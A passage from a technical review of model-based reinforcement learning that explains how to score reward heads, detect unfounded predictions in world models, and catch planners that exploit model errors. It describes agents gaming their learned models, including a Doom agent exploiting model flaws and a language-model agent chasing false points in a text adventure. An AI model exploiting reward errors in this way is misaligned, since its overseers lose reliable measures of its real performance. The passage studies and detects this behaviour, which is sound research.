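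Removing the image loss altogether also gave poor and erratic results, because rewards alone provide too little to learn from. Ma and colleagues' method, HarmonyDream, therefore balances the losses automatically. It gives each loss L its own learned scale σ and minimises

L ÷ σ + ln(1 + σ)

summed over the image, reward and latent-prediction losses. If the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the method rescales them to about 0.99 and 0.62, so neither dominates. With this change, the second-generation Dreamer succeeded in over 75% of attempts at a pushing task and over 90% at an assembly task, neither of which it had learned before.

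Dreamer's newer categorical reward loss is larger than the old one, but Ma and colleagues still found it about a hundred times smaller than the image loss in one set of robot tasks. HarmonyDream improved this version of Dreamer too. But in Crafter, where the images are simple and the important objects are easy to see, Ma and colleagues expected and found only marginal gains. The imbalance between the two losses is therefore probably not the main reason Dreamer misses rewards there.

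### What newer systems do instead

Later work hasn't overturned these findings, but many newer systems no longer rely on one head to learn exact rewards from a few examples. Some change which examples the model learns from most. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) replays sequences more often if they had high returns, poor reconstructions or large value errors, and reports faster learning, particularly where rewards are sparse. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) weights each episode by the inverse square root of its total reward's frequency, so an episode whose total is 100 times rarer gets ten times the weight.

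Robotics researchers often train a separate classifier to recognise success. *WMPO* (2025) applies one to short clips of an imagined video. It trains the classifier on batches with equal numbers of successes and failures, and uses validation tests to set the confidence threshold for success. Tharwat and colleagues end an imagined rollout once their classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90%, so the robot can't keep collecting reward for a finished task.

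Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, change what the reward head learns. They point out that even a perfect head outputs 0 almost everywhere when rewards are sparse, which gives TD-MPC2's planner no direction if the value head hasn't learned much either. Their version trains the reward head on

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the *potential* Φ comes from a slowly changing copy of the value head. On a real robot, it succeeded in 65% of attempts at pushing a cube, compared with 15% for an earlier method.

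This change makes the head's output easy to misread. If Φ were exactly the corridor's "always right" values, a step left from cell 3 would score 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.17, and the step onto the coin would score 1 + 0 − 1.00 = 0. An inspector who expected ordinary rewards would conclude that the head had missed the coin. When Li and colleagues add their method to Dreamer, they still train the reward head on real rewards and change only the critic's training, so the head's output keeps its usual meaning.

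### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trains a separate network for each of 26 Atari games to predict whether the next reward is positive, negative or zero. From the candidate networks for each game, Kim keeps the one with the highest *precision* for positive rewards, meaning the share of its predicted positive rewards that are real. Kim chooses precision because an agent can exploit a false reward, while a missed one is thought to be fairly harmless. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) supports this view. It simulated both kinds of error, and false rewards lowered the agent's final score more than missed ones did.

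But misses can also stop learning. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trained robot policies in a simulator with rewards from a learned judge of whether each attempt had succeeded. The paper measured the judge's precision and its *recall*, the share of real successes that it recognised:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall, 200 updates | about 0.98 | above 0.85 | improved steadily |
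| High recall, 500 updates | about 0.98 at first | 0.85–0.9, then fell sharply | rose from 55% to 70% success, then declined |
| Low recall, 200 updates | 0.7–0.8 | about 0.8 | stayed near 50% success |

The low-recall judge rarely accepted a failure, yet the policy didn't improve, because many good attempts received no more reward than mediocre ones. Each row is a single run, and the judges had different training data, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. These judges also score whole attempts, while a reward head scores single steps.

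The results are consistent if the damage depends on how many rewards the head already detects. *OS-Themis* (2026), which builds a judge for agents that operate computer interfaces, argues for accepting a few more misses to avoid false alarms only when recall is already high enough for learning. Dreamer without smoothing had low recall in Crafter, where it missed most kinds of reward. Smoothing added false alarms, and play got worse anyway. An inspector therefore needs to count both misses and false alarms.

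### Scoring the head event by event

The inspector first records new episodes, with every real reward labelled by kind, and then scores the head as follows:

1. Run the head on the encoded real states, and again on unrolled states, to separate errors in the head from errors in the world model.
2. Add up the head's outputs over a short window, such as five steps. Count a predicted event if the total exceeds half the size of the reward. This gives credit for a hedged prediction of 0.2 at each step.
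3. Match each real reward to the nearest predicted event within a fixed number of steps, using each predicted event only once.
4. Count matched rewards as hits, unmatched rewards as misses and unmatched predictions as false alarms. Record how early or late each hit was.
5. Report the counts separately for each kind of reward, and repeat them with a narrower and a wider window.

The inspector should choose the window before looking at the results, based on how long the reward's timing stays unclear from the observations. The same rule must apply to every head being compared, including those trained on smoothed rewards.

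Average error can give the opposite ranking. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps and 100 rewards of 1, and the inspector accepts predictions up to two steps early or late.

| Head | Mean squared error | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Predicts every reward one step early | 0.020 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts 60 rewards on time and 30 that never come | 0.007 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

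The second head is the most useful even though it has the largest average error. The first is correct on 99% of steps without detecting any rewards. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this problem for rare events in general. A low false-alarm rate per step can also be misleading. If a head detects all 100 rewards but also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 9,900 steps, about half of its predicted rewards are false.

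Totals across all kinds of reward can hide a complete failure to detect one kind. If 90 of 100 rewards are for a first task and 10 are for a second, a head that detects all of the first kind and none of the second has a recall of 90%. An agent trained on its predictions could still stall after the first task, as Dreamer did in RoboDesk.

The recordings should include near misses, such as rocks that land beside the truck, because those are the states most easily mistaken for success. A skilled agent rarely produces them, so the inspector may have to stage them or use recordings from earlier in training. The counts also need to be repeated as the policy changes. In the longest run of *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, the share of failures that the judge accepted rose from about 8% to 30% while the policy was still improving. Precision stayed high, partly because fewer attempts were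 failing, so an inspector who tracked only precision would have missed this early warning.

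## Telling from the agent's own signals when a prediction is unfounded

Every check so far compares a prediction with what the environment did. That isn't always possible, because a test may be too expensive or dangerous to run, or the agent may have to act before the outcome arrives. A head outputs a number even for a latent state unlike all of its training data, and nothing about the number looks unusual. Such predictions can be far off, as He and colleagues found for action sequences that MuZero rarely takes.

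Researchers have therefore looked for other quantities inside the agent that rise when a prediction is based on little training data. Some can be computed from the agent's existing prediction heads, while others require extra networks.

### Chance and lack of data

Suppose the coin is in the corridor in half of episodes, and the robot can't see it until it arrives. At cell 5, a well-trained reward head assigns 50% probability to each of the rewards 0 and 1. Researchers call this uncertainty *aleatoric* because it comes from chance, so more training won't remove it.

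Now suppose the robot enters a new corridor with a different floor. The head may again put 50% on each reward, but this time because its training data didn't determine which was right. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and a few visits would reduce it.

The bin probabilities are identical in the two cases, so they can't show which kind of uncertainty is present. Even a narrow peak may occur without data to support it. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state and an action can each be familiar even though the agent has never combined them. The model may still predict the result sharply.

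### Model-value inconsistency

An agent with a world model and a value head can estimate the value of one state in several ways. It can read the value head directly, or unroll the model for k steps and combine the predicted rewards with the value at the last step. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the estimates for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on as an ensemble. They call their disagreement *model-value inconsistency* and usually measure it by the standard deviation of the estimates.

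Suppose the discount is 0.9, the model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps, and the value head outputs 5, 5.5, 6 and 2 for the four successive states.

| Model steps | Reward at this step | Value after it | Estimate for the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 2 = 2.27 |

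The mean is 4.27 and the standard deviation is 1.16. Nearly all of the disagreement arises at the third step. Before that step the value head outputs 6, but the reward and discounted value that follow add up to only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The standard deviation doesn't show whether the 6 is too high, the 2 is too low, or the model has moved to a state that the real environment would not reach.

With a perfect model and a perfect value function, the estimates would be equal for every k. Learned networks come close to this where they have plenty of data. Where they have less, the estimates usually have different errors because each one combines the networks differently.

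The running forecast also changes when the imagined actions depart from the policy whose value the head predicts, or when the model happens to sample unusually good or bad next states. To rule out these causes, an inspector must take the actions from that policy and, if the model samples its next states, average over many rollouts.

MuZero's conversion from bins to a number can also make its reward and value estimates disagree, even in a completely familiar state. Suppose each of the next ten steps offers a separate 10% chance of a reward of 100, and nothing follows. Ignoring the discount, the average return is 100. A perfect reward head outputs 2.66 at each step, or 27 in total, while a perfect value head outputs about 68. Converting each bin to raw units before averaging gives about 100 for both the total reward and the value.

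### Inconsistency under changed conditions

Filos and colleagues first tested the signal in a 5×5 grid, using training data that excluded every move into the top left cell. The estimates disagreed more in that cell than in the visited ones. With 20 model steps, the pattern of disagreement across the grid resembled that among separately trained value functions.

They then trained Muesli, a relative of MuZero, on five Procgen games and varied the number of training levels. Inconsistency was always low on the training levels and higher on new ones. With more training levels, inconsistency on the new levels fell and the agent played them better. These results are averages over whole sets of levels, so they show that the signal responds to unfamiliar levels, but not how reliably it identifies a single wrong value.

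The evidence from Dreamer is less direct. Filos and colleagues made a walking task harder by setting all rewards below a threshold to zero, then had the agent plan with the average of its value estimates. In some runs they also added the standard deviation of the estimates as a bonus, so that the agent sought out states where the estimates disagreed.

| Agent | Rewards below 0.3 removed | Rewards below 0.5 removed |
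|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the average | 690 | 210 |
| Planning with the average plus the bonus | 1,000 | 330 |
| The same, with five separate value functions | 980 | 280 |

Since the bonus helped, inconsistency is very likely related to what the agent still had to learn. But each score is an average of only three runs, and a signal can help guide exploration without being accurate enough to check a particular prediction.

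### Why agreement proves little

If the estimates differ, at least one is wrong, but they can all be wrong even when they agree, since they come from the same data and networks.

The faulty corridor model predicts a reward of 1 for a step left from cell 1. A critic that learns from imagined rollouts in which the robot walks left settles on values of 1 for cell 1 and 0.90 for cell 2. The estimates for cell 2 with zero, one and two model steps are then all 0.90, so they are fully consistent even though the true return is 0.

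Filos and colleagues note that the Dreamer they used learns its values only from imagined rollouts, so training makes its critic consistent with its model. In the *Nature* version, the second critic loss lets some errors show as disagreement between the two. In the earlier example where the reward head missed the coin, the critic gave cell 4 a value of 0.23, while one model step gave an estimate of 0. Dreamer 4 doesn't have the second loss, so both estimates would be 0.

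Some agents even learn to agree with themselves as an explicit goal. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, added a loss to Muesli that reduces the gap between the two sides of the value equation in imagined rollouts. Its simplest form is

loss = (r + γv(s′) − v(s))²

where all three terms are the agent's own predictions. A model that predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere makes this loss zero. When training could adjust all three terms, the agent did badly on *Sokoban* and five Atari games, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it was drifting towards such empty solutions. A version that treats r + γv(s′) as a fixed training target learned faster than ordinary Muesli in all but one of these games. It also gave a modest improvement across 57 Atari games.

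The agents still needed their ordinary losses on real experience, because self-consistency alone was not enough. In small test problems, noise in the reward predictions spread into the predicted transitions and from there into the values.

The most effective version also trained the estimates to agree on altered latent states. It multiplied each number in the state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and chose half of the imagined actions at random. An inspector would want the estimates to disagree in unfamiliar situations like these. After such training, low inconsistency on a strange state may reflect only the extra loss.

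### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. For K networks with predictions f₁ to f_K and average f̄, a common measure of disagreement is

u = Σₖ ‖fₖ − f̄‖² ÷ (K − 1)

Disagreement between networks distinguishes lack of data from chance better than prediction error does. If five networks learn to predict a fair coin flip (0 or 1) by squared error, their predictions all approach 0.5. Each prediction is still wrong by 0.5 on every flip, but the disagreement shrinks towards zero.

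Zidan and colleagues describe several established uses of model uncertainty. Plan2Explore rewards an agent for reaching states where the ensemble disagrees, and MBPO uses an ensemble to limit the length of imagined rollouts. MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty from the imagined reward. MOReL ends a rollout once it leaves the region the data cover.

The networks in these ensembles often predict the next latent state rather than the reward or value. Their predictions may differ over a passing cloud that has no effect on reward, or match in a state where the reward head is wrong. An inspector can measure the spread across TD-MPC2's five value heads without training anything, but all five learn from the same targets and share any error in them.

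### Carrying uncertainty through MuZero's search

A warning that a prediction is unfounded affects the agent's behaviour only if the planner receives it. MuZero's ordinary search averages value estimates, ignoring how much data supports each one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures and defences, treats prediction and evaluation as separate stages to distinguish incorrectly predicted futures from unsafe choices among the predicted futures.

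Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pass an uncertainty estimate up the tree alongside the value. If the errors along a path of n steps are independent, the variance of its return is

Var(r₁) + γ²Var(r₂) + … + γ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾Var(rₙ) + γ²ⁿVar(vₙ)

Suppose a two-step path has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 for its rewards and 0.5 for the value at its end. With a discount of 0.9, the standard deviation of the path's total return is 0.45 if the errors are independent. If they may be correlated, the upper limit is the discounted sum of the standard deviations, 0.69.

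At each position, the method averages the standard deviations of all the paths it has tried, so fifteen paths that each have a standard deviation of 0.45 still give 0.45. Unlike Guei and colleagues' argument about averaging, the method doesn't assume that errors on different paths cancel.

The search then ranks actions by value plus β times the standard deviation. With a positive β it favours uncertain actions, which suits exploration, and with a negative β it avoids them. Oren and colleagues suggest a negative β for reducing overestimated values, but their experiments test exploration.

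One experiment used Deep Sea, a grid in which a single sequence of moves leads to the reward and each correct move carries a small penalty. AlphaZero failed at every grid size, except in one run on the smallest grid, where the initial data happened to include a successful attempt. A MuZero agent that estimated uncertainty but didn't pass it through the search solved the 40×40 grid in two of five runs and never solved the 50×50 grid. The full method, which passes uncertainty through the search, learned much faster with both MuZero's learned model and the true model.

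The method still needs estimates of the individual variances, which Oren and colleagues got from visit counts or *random network distillation*. In the latter, one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and does so poorly on new inputs. The choice of estimate can make a large difference. In a programming task, an AlphaZero agent found a correct program much sooner when it counted only the program's inputs and outputs than when it counted complete states.

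The MuZero experiments also left out the growing uncertainty about which state the agent will be in after several imagined steps. Measuring the novelty of each imagined state doesn't capture this uncertainty, because a wrong prediction can lead to a familiar state.

### Discarding doubtful rollouts

Detecting unfounded predictions during Dreamer's training can keep the actor and critic from learning from bad rollouts. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues train five small networks alongside Dreamer's world model. Each network predicts the encoding of the next observation from the current latent state and action.

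The method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the disagreement at each imagined depth. It flags a state if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that depth, and discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged (four in a 16-step rollout). It also adds the disagreement to the reward, so that the agent explores places its model hasn't yet learned.

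In a simulated highway-driving task, the agent earned a reward of 476, compared with 375 for ordinary Dreamer. It averaged 608 on six control tasks, compared with Dreamer's 457, although Liu and colleagues had chosen tasks on which Dreamer did much worse from images than from direct measurements of the robot's state. Filtering and exploration each improved the driving agent on their own, and combining them improved it further.

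The driving agent became safer on only some measures. Its crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064, but it also drove 28% further, so its crash intensity per metre stayed about the same.

The filter compares rollouts only with one another. If all of them become equally unreliable, the running mean rises too, so the filter discards few. It also assumes that disagreement stays high in a bad rollout.

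### How imagined rollouts drift back to familiar ground

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on the type of world model Dreamer uses and found that it fails. The imagined robot can return to states well covered by the model's training data while the real robot ends up in an entirely different state.

Suppose, for example, that the corridor has a side branch, a dead end that the robot has never seen. Almost all of the model's data come from the main corridor, so its first prediction from the branch may be a latent state much like the one for cell 3. The ensemble's predictions disagree at this first step. After that, the imagined robot moves from cell 3 to the coin through transitions that every network has learned. Disagreement drops to its normal level and the reward head predicts 1, even though the real robot is still facing a wall.

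Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged "cheetah", hopping, and running with a walker. One set of agents used continuous latent states, and another used categorical ones, as later versions of Dreamer do. They trained each combination of task and latent type five times, for a million environment steps per run. Each run had an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.

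To compare imagined rollouts with the simulator, they trained an additional decoder that converts latent states into body positions. Training it had a negligible effect on the agents' performance. They then ran the world model forward 50 steps, with the policy choosing the actions, and carried out the same actions in the simulator. From each training run they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten rollouts from each state. Each point on their curves averages 500 rollouts.

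| Starting states | Disagreement during the rollout | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (lowest disagreement) | low and stable | grew |
| Unfamiliar (highest disagreement) | high at first, then quickly fell to the familiar level | grew |

Berger and colleagues attribute this to *attractors*, familiar regions of the latent space that draw rollouts in. When they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew an arrow for each typical step, rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main streams of arrows. For comparison, they ran an ensemble model that works directly on body positions and speeds in a similar cheetah task. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with high error and high disagreement.

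The ensemble's disagreement indicates how well the networks can predict the next step from the current imagined state, but not whether the real agent would be in that state. If a wrong step takes a rollout to a state that resembles the training data, disagreement on later steps won't reveal the error.

Some of the fall in disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose the unfamiliar states. The states with the highest readings include some that were high by chance, and their next readings would tend to be lower anyway. But this can't explain why the position error kept growing while disagreement stayed low, and the familiar starting states show the same mismatch. The evidence that attractors are the cause is weaker, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues call observations rather than definitive findings.

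### When the drift raises predicted returns

Berger and colleagues also compared the reward head's outputs with the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions. Each average covers 5,000 rollouts, with 1,000 random starting states per training run. The model predicted reward accurately when it received a new observation before each prediction, but without observations it systematically predicted too much reward, whether its latent states were continuous or categorical. The paper shows the size of this error only as curves.

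This is probably because a trained agent spends much of its time doing well, so the states its model has trained on most have high rewards. A rollout that drifts towards those states predicts reward the real agent wouldn't receive. If an agent's data came mostly from failures, the same drift could make the predictions too low. All four tasks give rewards frequently, so the result may not apply to tasks with a single reward at the end.

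These errors appear even before any optimisation that favours them. Dreamer's critic can learn to include the excess reward in its values, which would then agree with the model's inflated forecasts. But Dreamer trains on 16-step rollouts rather than 50-step ones, which limits how far each rollout can drift.

Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Berger and colleagues', because disagreement rose with imagined depth in all four of Liu and colleagues' sets of tasks. But Liu and colleagues rewarded their agent for seeking disagreement, and their networks predicted the encoding of the next observation, whereas Berger and colleagues' networks predicted the next latent state. Disagreement can also rise on average without identifying the worst rollouts. Liu and colleagues' task scores show that their method helps training, but low disagreement in one rollout is still weak evidence that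 its predicted return is right.

### Carrying doubt along the rollout

If only the first step from an unfamiliar state gives a warning, the agent has to remember it. The method of Wen and colleagues, LucidWM, does this by giving each imagined transition a *doubt* between 0 and 1. The network that predicts the next latent state also outputs an amount of evidence S, and the doubt is

u = 2 ÷ (2 + S)

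An additional loss lowers the evidence wherever the training data don't support it. The 1% uniform noise in ordinary Dreamer is equivalent to using a fixed S of 198, whether or not the transition is familiar.

The *trust* in a step with doubt u is (1 − u) ÷ 0.99, and the trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in each of its steps. Ten steps with a doubt of 0.10 leave a trust of 0.39. One very doubtful step lowers the trust in everything after it, even if the rollout returns to familiar states.

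Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other signals on four world models. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze and measured how well each signal distinguished the new room from familiar ones. In another, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured by what factor each signal rose. The table gives some of the results for Dreamer.

| Signal | New room (0.5 = chance) | Random actions, walker (1 = no change) | Random actions, cheetah (1 = no change) |
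|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, the spread of the predicted distribution | 0.31 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Random network distillation | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble on latent states | 0.33 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LucidWM | 0.77 | 1.30 | 2.33 |

Scores below 0.5 mean the signal rated the new room as more familiar than the old ones. But the same kind of ensemble scored 0.83 in the maze on another world model, EMERALD, so an inspector can't assume that a signal validated on one architecture will work on another.

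LucidWM also requires training the world model in a new way, so it can't help with inspecting an agent that is already trained. When Wen and colleagues applied its formula to an ordinary Dreamer, the maze score was only 0.24.

Such an inspector can still use one simple signal, the number of unroll steps. Wen and colleagues discarded the fifth of imagined steps that ranked worst on each signal and measured how much the average prediction error fell. Across all depths, discarding the deepest steps worked as well as discarding steps by trust or entropy. Trust added information only among steps at the same depth, where discarding the least trusted ones reduced the error by up to 23%. Using entropy at the same depth reduced the error by almost nothing on two of the three tasks.

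### Signals that did track the error

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report better results for a video model built like Dreamer 4, with 350 million parameters. They used three signals that need no extra training:

- **Round trip:** decode the predicted latent state into a picture, encode the picture again and measure how far the latent state has moved.
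- **Instability:** measure how much the prediction still changes during the last stages of generating a frame.
- **Variation:** generate the next latent state several times with different random noise and measure the spread.

They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. Over 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 tasks, each signal's correlation with the error of the imagined video was about 0.80 in absolute value. The errors were concentrated where the training data were sparse.

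This result is compatible with *Biased Dreams* because the models and measurements differ. Hansen and Wang pooled 200 tasks, so part of the correlation may arise because some tasks are consistently harder than others. They also measured error in pixels, which can miss a small object that determines the reward. The variation signal is also weaker in random environments, where even a perfect model's repeated predictions should differ.

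One of their examples resembles the drift towards familiar states. A model shown a new maze layout may redraw it with the walls of a maze from its training data. The round-trip signal would miss this if the false maze survived decoding and encoding unchanged. Still, the signal averaged 3.86 on ten unseen tasks and fell to 1.00 after training on 50 episodes of human play for each task.

### Testing a signal before relying on it

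The same signal can work on one agent and fail on another, so an inspector should test it on the agent in question. The test needs unfamiliar situations whose real outcomes are available, such as new levels, repainted walls or a newly opened door in a simulator. The inspector records the signal for each prediction, obtains the real return and checks whether high readings go with large errors. Deep rollouts and hard tasks have larger errors anyway, so the inspector should compare predictions at the same depth and within the same task. Otherwise, a signal that only tracks depth or difficulty could appear to work.

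The inspector can set an alarm threshold from readings on familiar states. Wen and colleagues used the 99th percentile of those readings, and their maze agent turned back only after the reading exceeded it for three frames in a row. For an imagined rollout, the inspector should keep the highest reading since the last real observation rather than the latest, because the rollout may have drifted back to familiar states. This can still miss errors that build up from a familiar start, as they did in Berger and colleagues' experiments. The inspector should therefore compare a long rollout with reality before relying on its predicted return, even if it raised no alarm.

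## Detecting plans and policies that exploit prediction errors

A planner simulates many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Some predictions are too high and others too low, and a plan is more likely to be picked if its prediction is too high. The plans an agent carries out therefore tend to be ones whose return the model overestimates, even if the model's errors average zero over all plans.

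### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would all earn the same return in the environment, and each predicted return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest prediction will then exceed the true return by about 2.5 on average. This excess grows slowly with the number of plans.

| Plans compared | Average excess of the highest prediction |
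|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 512 | 3.04 |

This overrating does not reduce the agent's return, because all the plans are equally good. If the true returns also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans is predicted to return 3.55 more than the average plan. Half of that lead is error, so the plan's true return is only 1.77 above average. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, the predicted lead is 7.9 and the real lead is 0.8.

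In real planners, the excess due to selection can be smaller or larger than in this example. TD-MPC2 scores 512 candidate sequences per round, but their errors are correlated because they all start from the same state and pass through the same networks. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half. However, the planner also shifts its sampling towards the highest-scoring sequences and repeats this at least six times, so an error that raised scores in early rounds draws more candidates in later ones. Errors also may not follow a normal distribution. A single false reward, like the one at the wall in the faulty corridor model, can raise a sequence's score above those of all the accurately predicted sequences.

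Each training update makes Dreamer's actor more likely to choose actions with high predicted returns, whether the predictions are right or wrong. This is similar to selecting from a list of candidates, although the actor has no such list when it runs.

### Comparing chosen plans with random ones

If a chosen plan earns less than predicted, selection may not be the reason, since the model might overrate every plan. The inspector needs a comparison group. In a simulator that can return to a saved state, the test works as follows:

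1. Save the state, let the planner choose an action sequence, and record its predicted return.
2. Draw other sequences for the same state, some at random and some from the policy prior, and record their predicted returns.
3. Restore the state before each sequence, carry out the actions and add up the discounted real rewards.
4. If the prediction includes the value head's output, let the episode continue under the policy whose return that head is meant to predict.
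5. Subtract the real return from the predicted one, keep the sign, and average over many starting states.

The results might look like this:

| Plans | Predicted return | Real return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the planner | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Random | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The model overestimates random plans by 1 and chosen plans by 5, so choosing adds 4 to the error. Planning still helps because the chosen plans actually earn 3 more than the random ones, although the model predicted 7 more. If the chosen plans had earned only 3 in total, the agent would have done better by picking a plan at random.

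Random sequences provide a baseline of unselected plans, but MuZero's models were less accurate on unlikely actions, so differences in how often the model saw the actions in training could hide the effect of selection. Sequences from the policy prior should reduce this problem because they are closer to what the agent normally does. Recording the spread of the gaps in each group is also useful. If the gaps of random plans average zero but have a standard deviation of 2, choosing the best of 100 could produce a gap of up to about 5 by chance alone.

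TD-MPC2 carries out only the first action of its plan before planning again, so it may never carry out the full sequence it scored. To test the prediction, the inspector has to carry out the whole sequence. To learn how much the error harms the agent's performance, the inspector should also let the agent replan as usual, because a new observation can correct a mistake before the agent acts on it.

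With a trained Dreamer actor, the inspector compares policies instead of plans. The inspector runs the current actor and several earlier versions from the same starting states, once in the model and once in the environment. If the predicted return rises from version to version while the real return stays level, the later training has mostly taught the actor to raise the prediction.

For a planner, the inspector can vary the number of candidates or simulations in the same way. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's *Breakout* scores dropped with very large searches, which is the kind of result that warrants this check.

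### Two agents that followed false predictions

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which helped popularise training inside a learned model. The agent, trained entirely inside the model, had to dodge fireballs in a game based on *Doom*, and its score was the number of time steps it survived. In some runs it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and made partly formed fireballs disappear. With the model's randomness set low, the agent survived about 2,090 steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random.

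Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model's predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't rely on any one flaw. With the best amount of randomness, the agent survived about 920 steps in the imagined game and 1,090 in the real one. The imagined game had become harder than the real one, and the skill the agent learned in it transferred to the real game.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as both the agent and the world model of a text adventure. They prompted the model to write the game's replies so that the agent could practise without further use of the real game. In the game *Detective*, the agent was in a closet and tried the command "dance". The imagined reply was a rejection of the command, followed by a ten-point increase in the score. The agent next reasoned that silly actions must earn points and tried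 "sing".

Here the false reward was accidental, and the agent then sought more like it. An inspector could catch this kind of error without the real game, because the reply contradicts itself by awarding points for a failed command. A numerical reward head gives no such clue. Gou and colleagues present the exchange as an illustration and don't estimate how often such errors occur.

The researchers trained agents on decisions made in three ways, which differed in how much the world model contributed. The agents' scores, given as percentages of each game's maximum, suggest that the imagined replies hurt performance substantially in this game.

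| Source of the training decisions | *Detective* | Average of five games |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 decisions with imagined replies | 42.7 | – |
| Two decisions with one imagined reply | 71.8 | 40.1 |
| One decision, no imagined reply | 82.9 | 49.8 |

The pattern didn't hold in *Acorncourt*, another of the games, where the version with one imagined reply scored 53.6 and the version without any scored 34.9. The comparison also doesn't separate false rewards from other errors, such as imagined replies that ended with a command the agent was supposed to choose itself.

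### Overestimated values in TD-MPC2

An agent can also exploit errors in its value head. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much TD-MPC2's value head overestimates the return of the agent's own policy prior. They ran the policy prior without the planner for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted return with the value head's prediction. They averaged each result over three training runs.

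| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the last task, the value head predicted about 23 times the real return. A ratio like this can exaggerate the problem when the real return is close to zero. Spieler and Behnke (2026) trained TD-MPC2 on the same running task in *Dream-MPC* and found that the policy prior alone scored only 8, compared with 136 when the planner chose the actions. So the absolute error may be less dramatic than the ratio, but the value head still badly overestimates the policy prior's return.

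In this case, the policy prior selects overrated actions, because training moves it towards whichever action the value head scores highest, even if that score is too high. In most forms of reinforcement learning, the agent would then take the overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate. In TD-MPC2, however, the planner chooses the actions the agent takes, so the recorded data may contain too few of the actions that the policy prior would choose to correct the error.

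Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph that has two end states. A planner that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always reaches the better end state, which gives a reward of 10. It never visits the worse one, so it never learns that it overrates that state. When it later starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed its values without planning would have visited the overrated state early on and corrected the error.

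They also prove that planning H steps ahead reduces the agent's dependence on the value head by at least a factor of γᴴ⁻¹ compared with acting on the values directly. They use this to explain why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite large value errors. With three-step plans and a discount of 0.99, however, the factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%. Another possible explanation is that the value head overrates all the candidates by similar amounts, which would not change their ranking. The chosen-versus-random test could show whether this happens, but the overestimates in the table are for the policy prior's actions, not the sequences the planner chose.

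Their remedy adds a training term that keeps the policy prior close to the actions in the recorded data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. They report large improvements over TD-MPC2, especially on the humanoid tasks.

Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a task in which the dog runs. They found a smaller overestimate early in training, which became an underestimate by the end. They also tested BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns to imitate the planner, and found smaller value errors. This supports Lin and colleagues' explanation, since imitation brings the policy prior closer to the recorded data. But TD-MPC2's error changed sign during training, so an inspector can't assume its values are too high without measuring them.

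### A small gap on Acrobot

Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, seems prone to exploiting prediction errors. It takes five action sequences from the agent's policy and adjusts each one by *gradient ascent*, which changes the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest, even if the increase comes from an error in the reward head.

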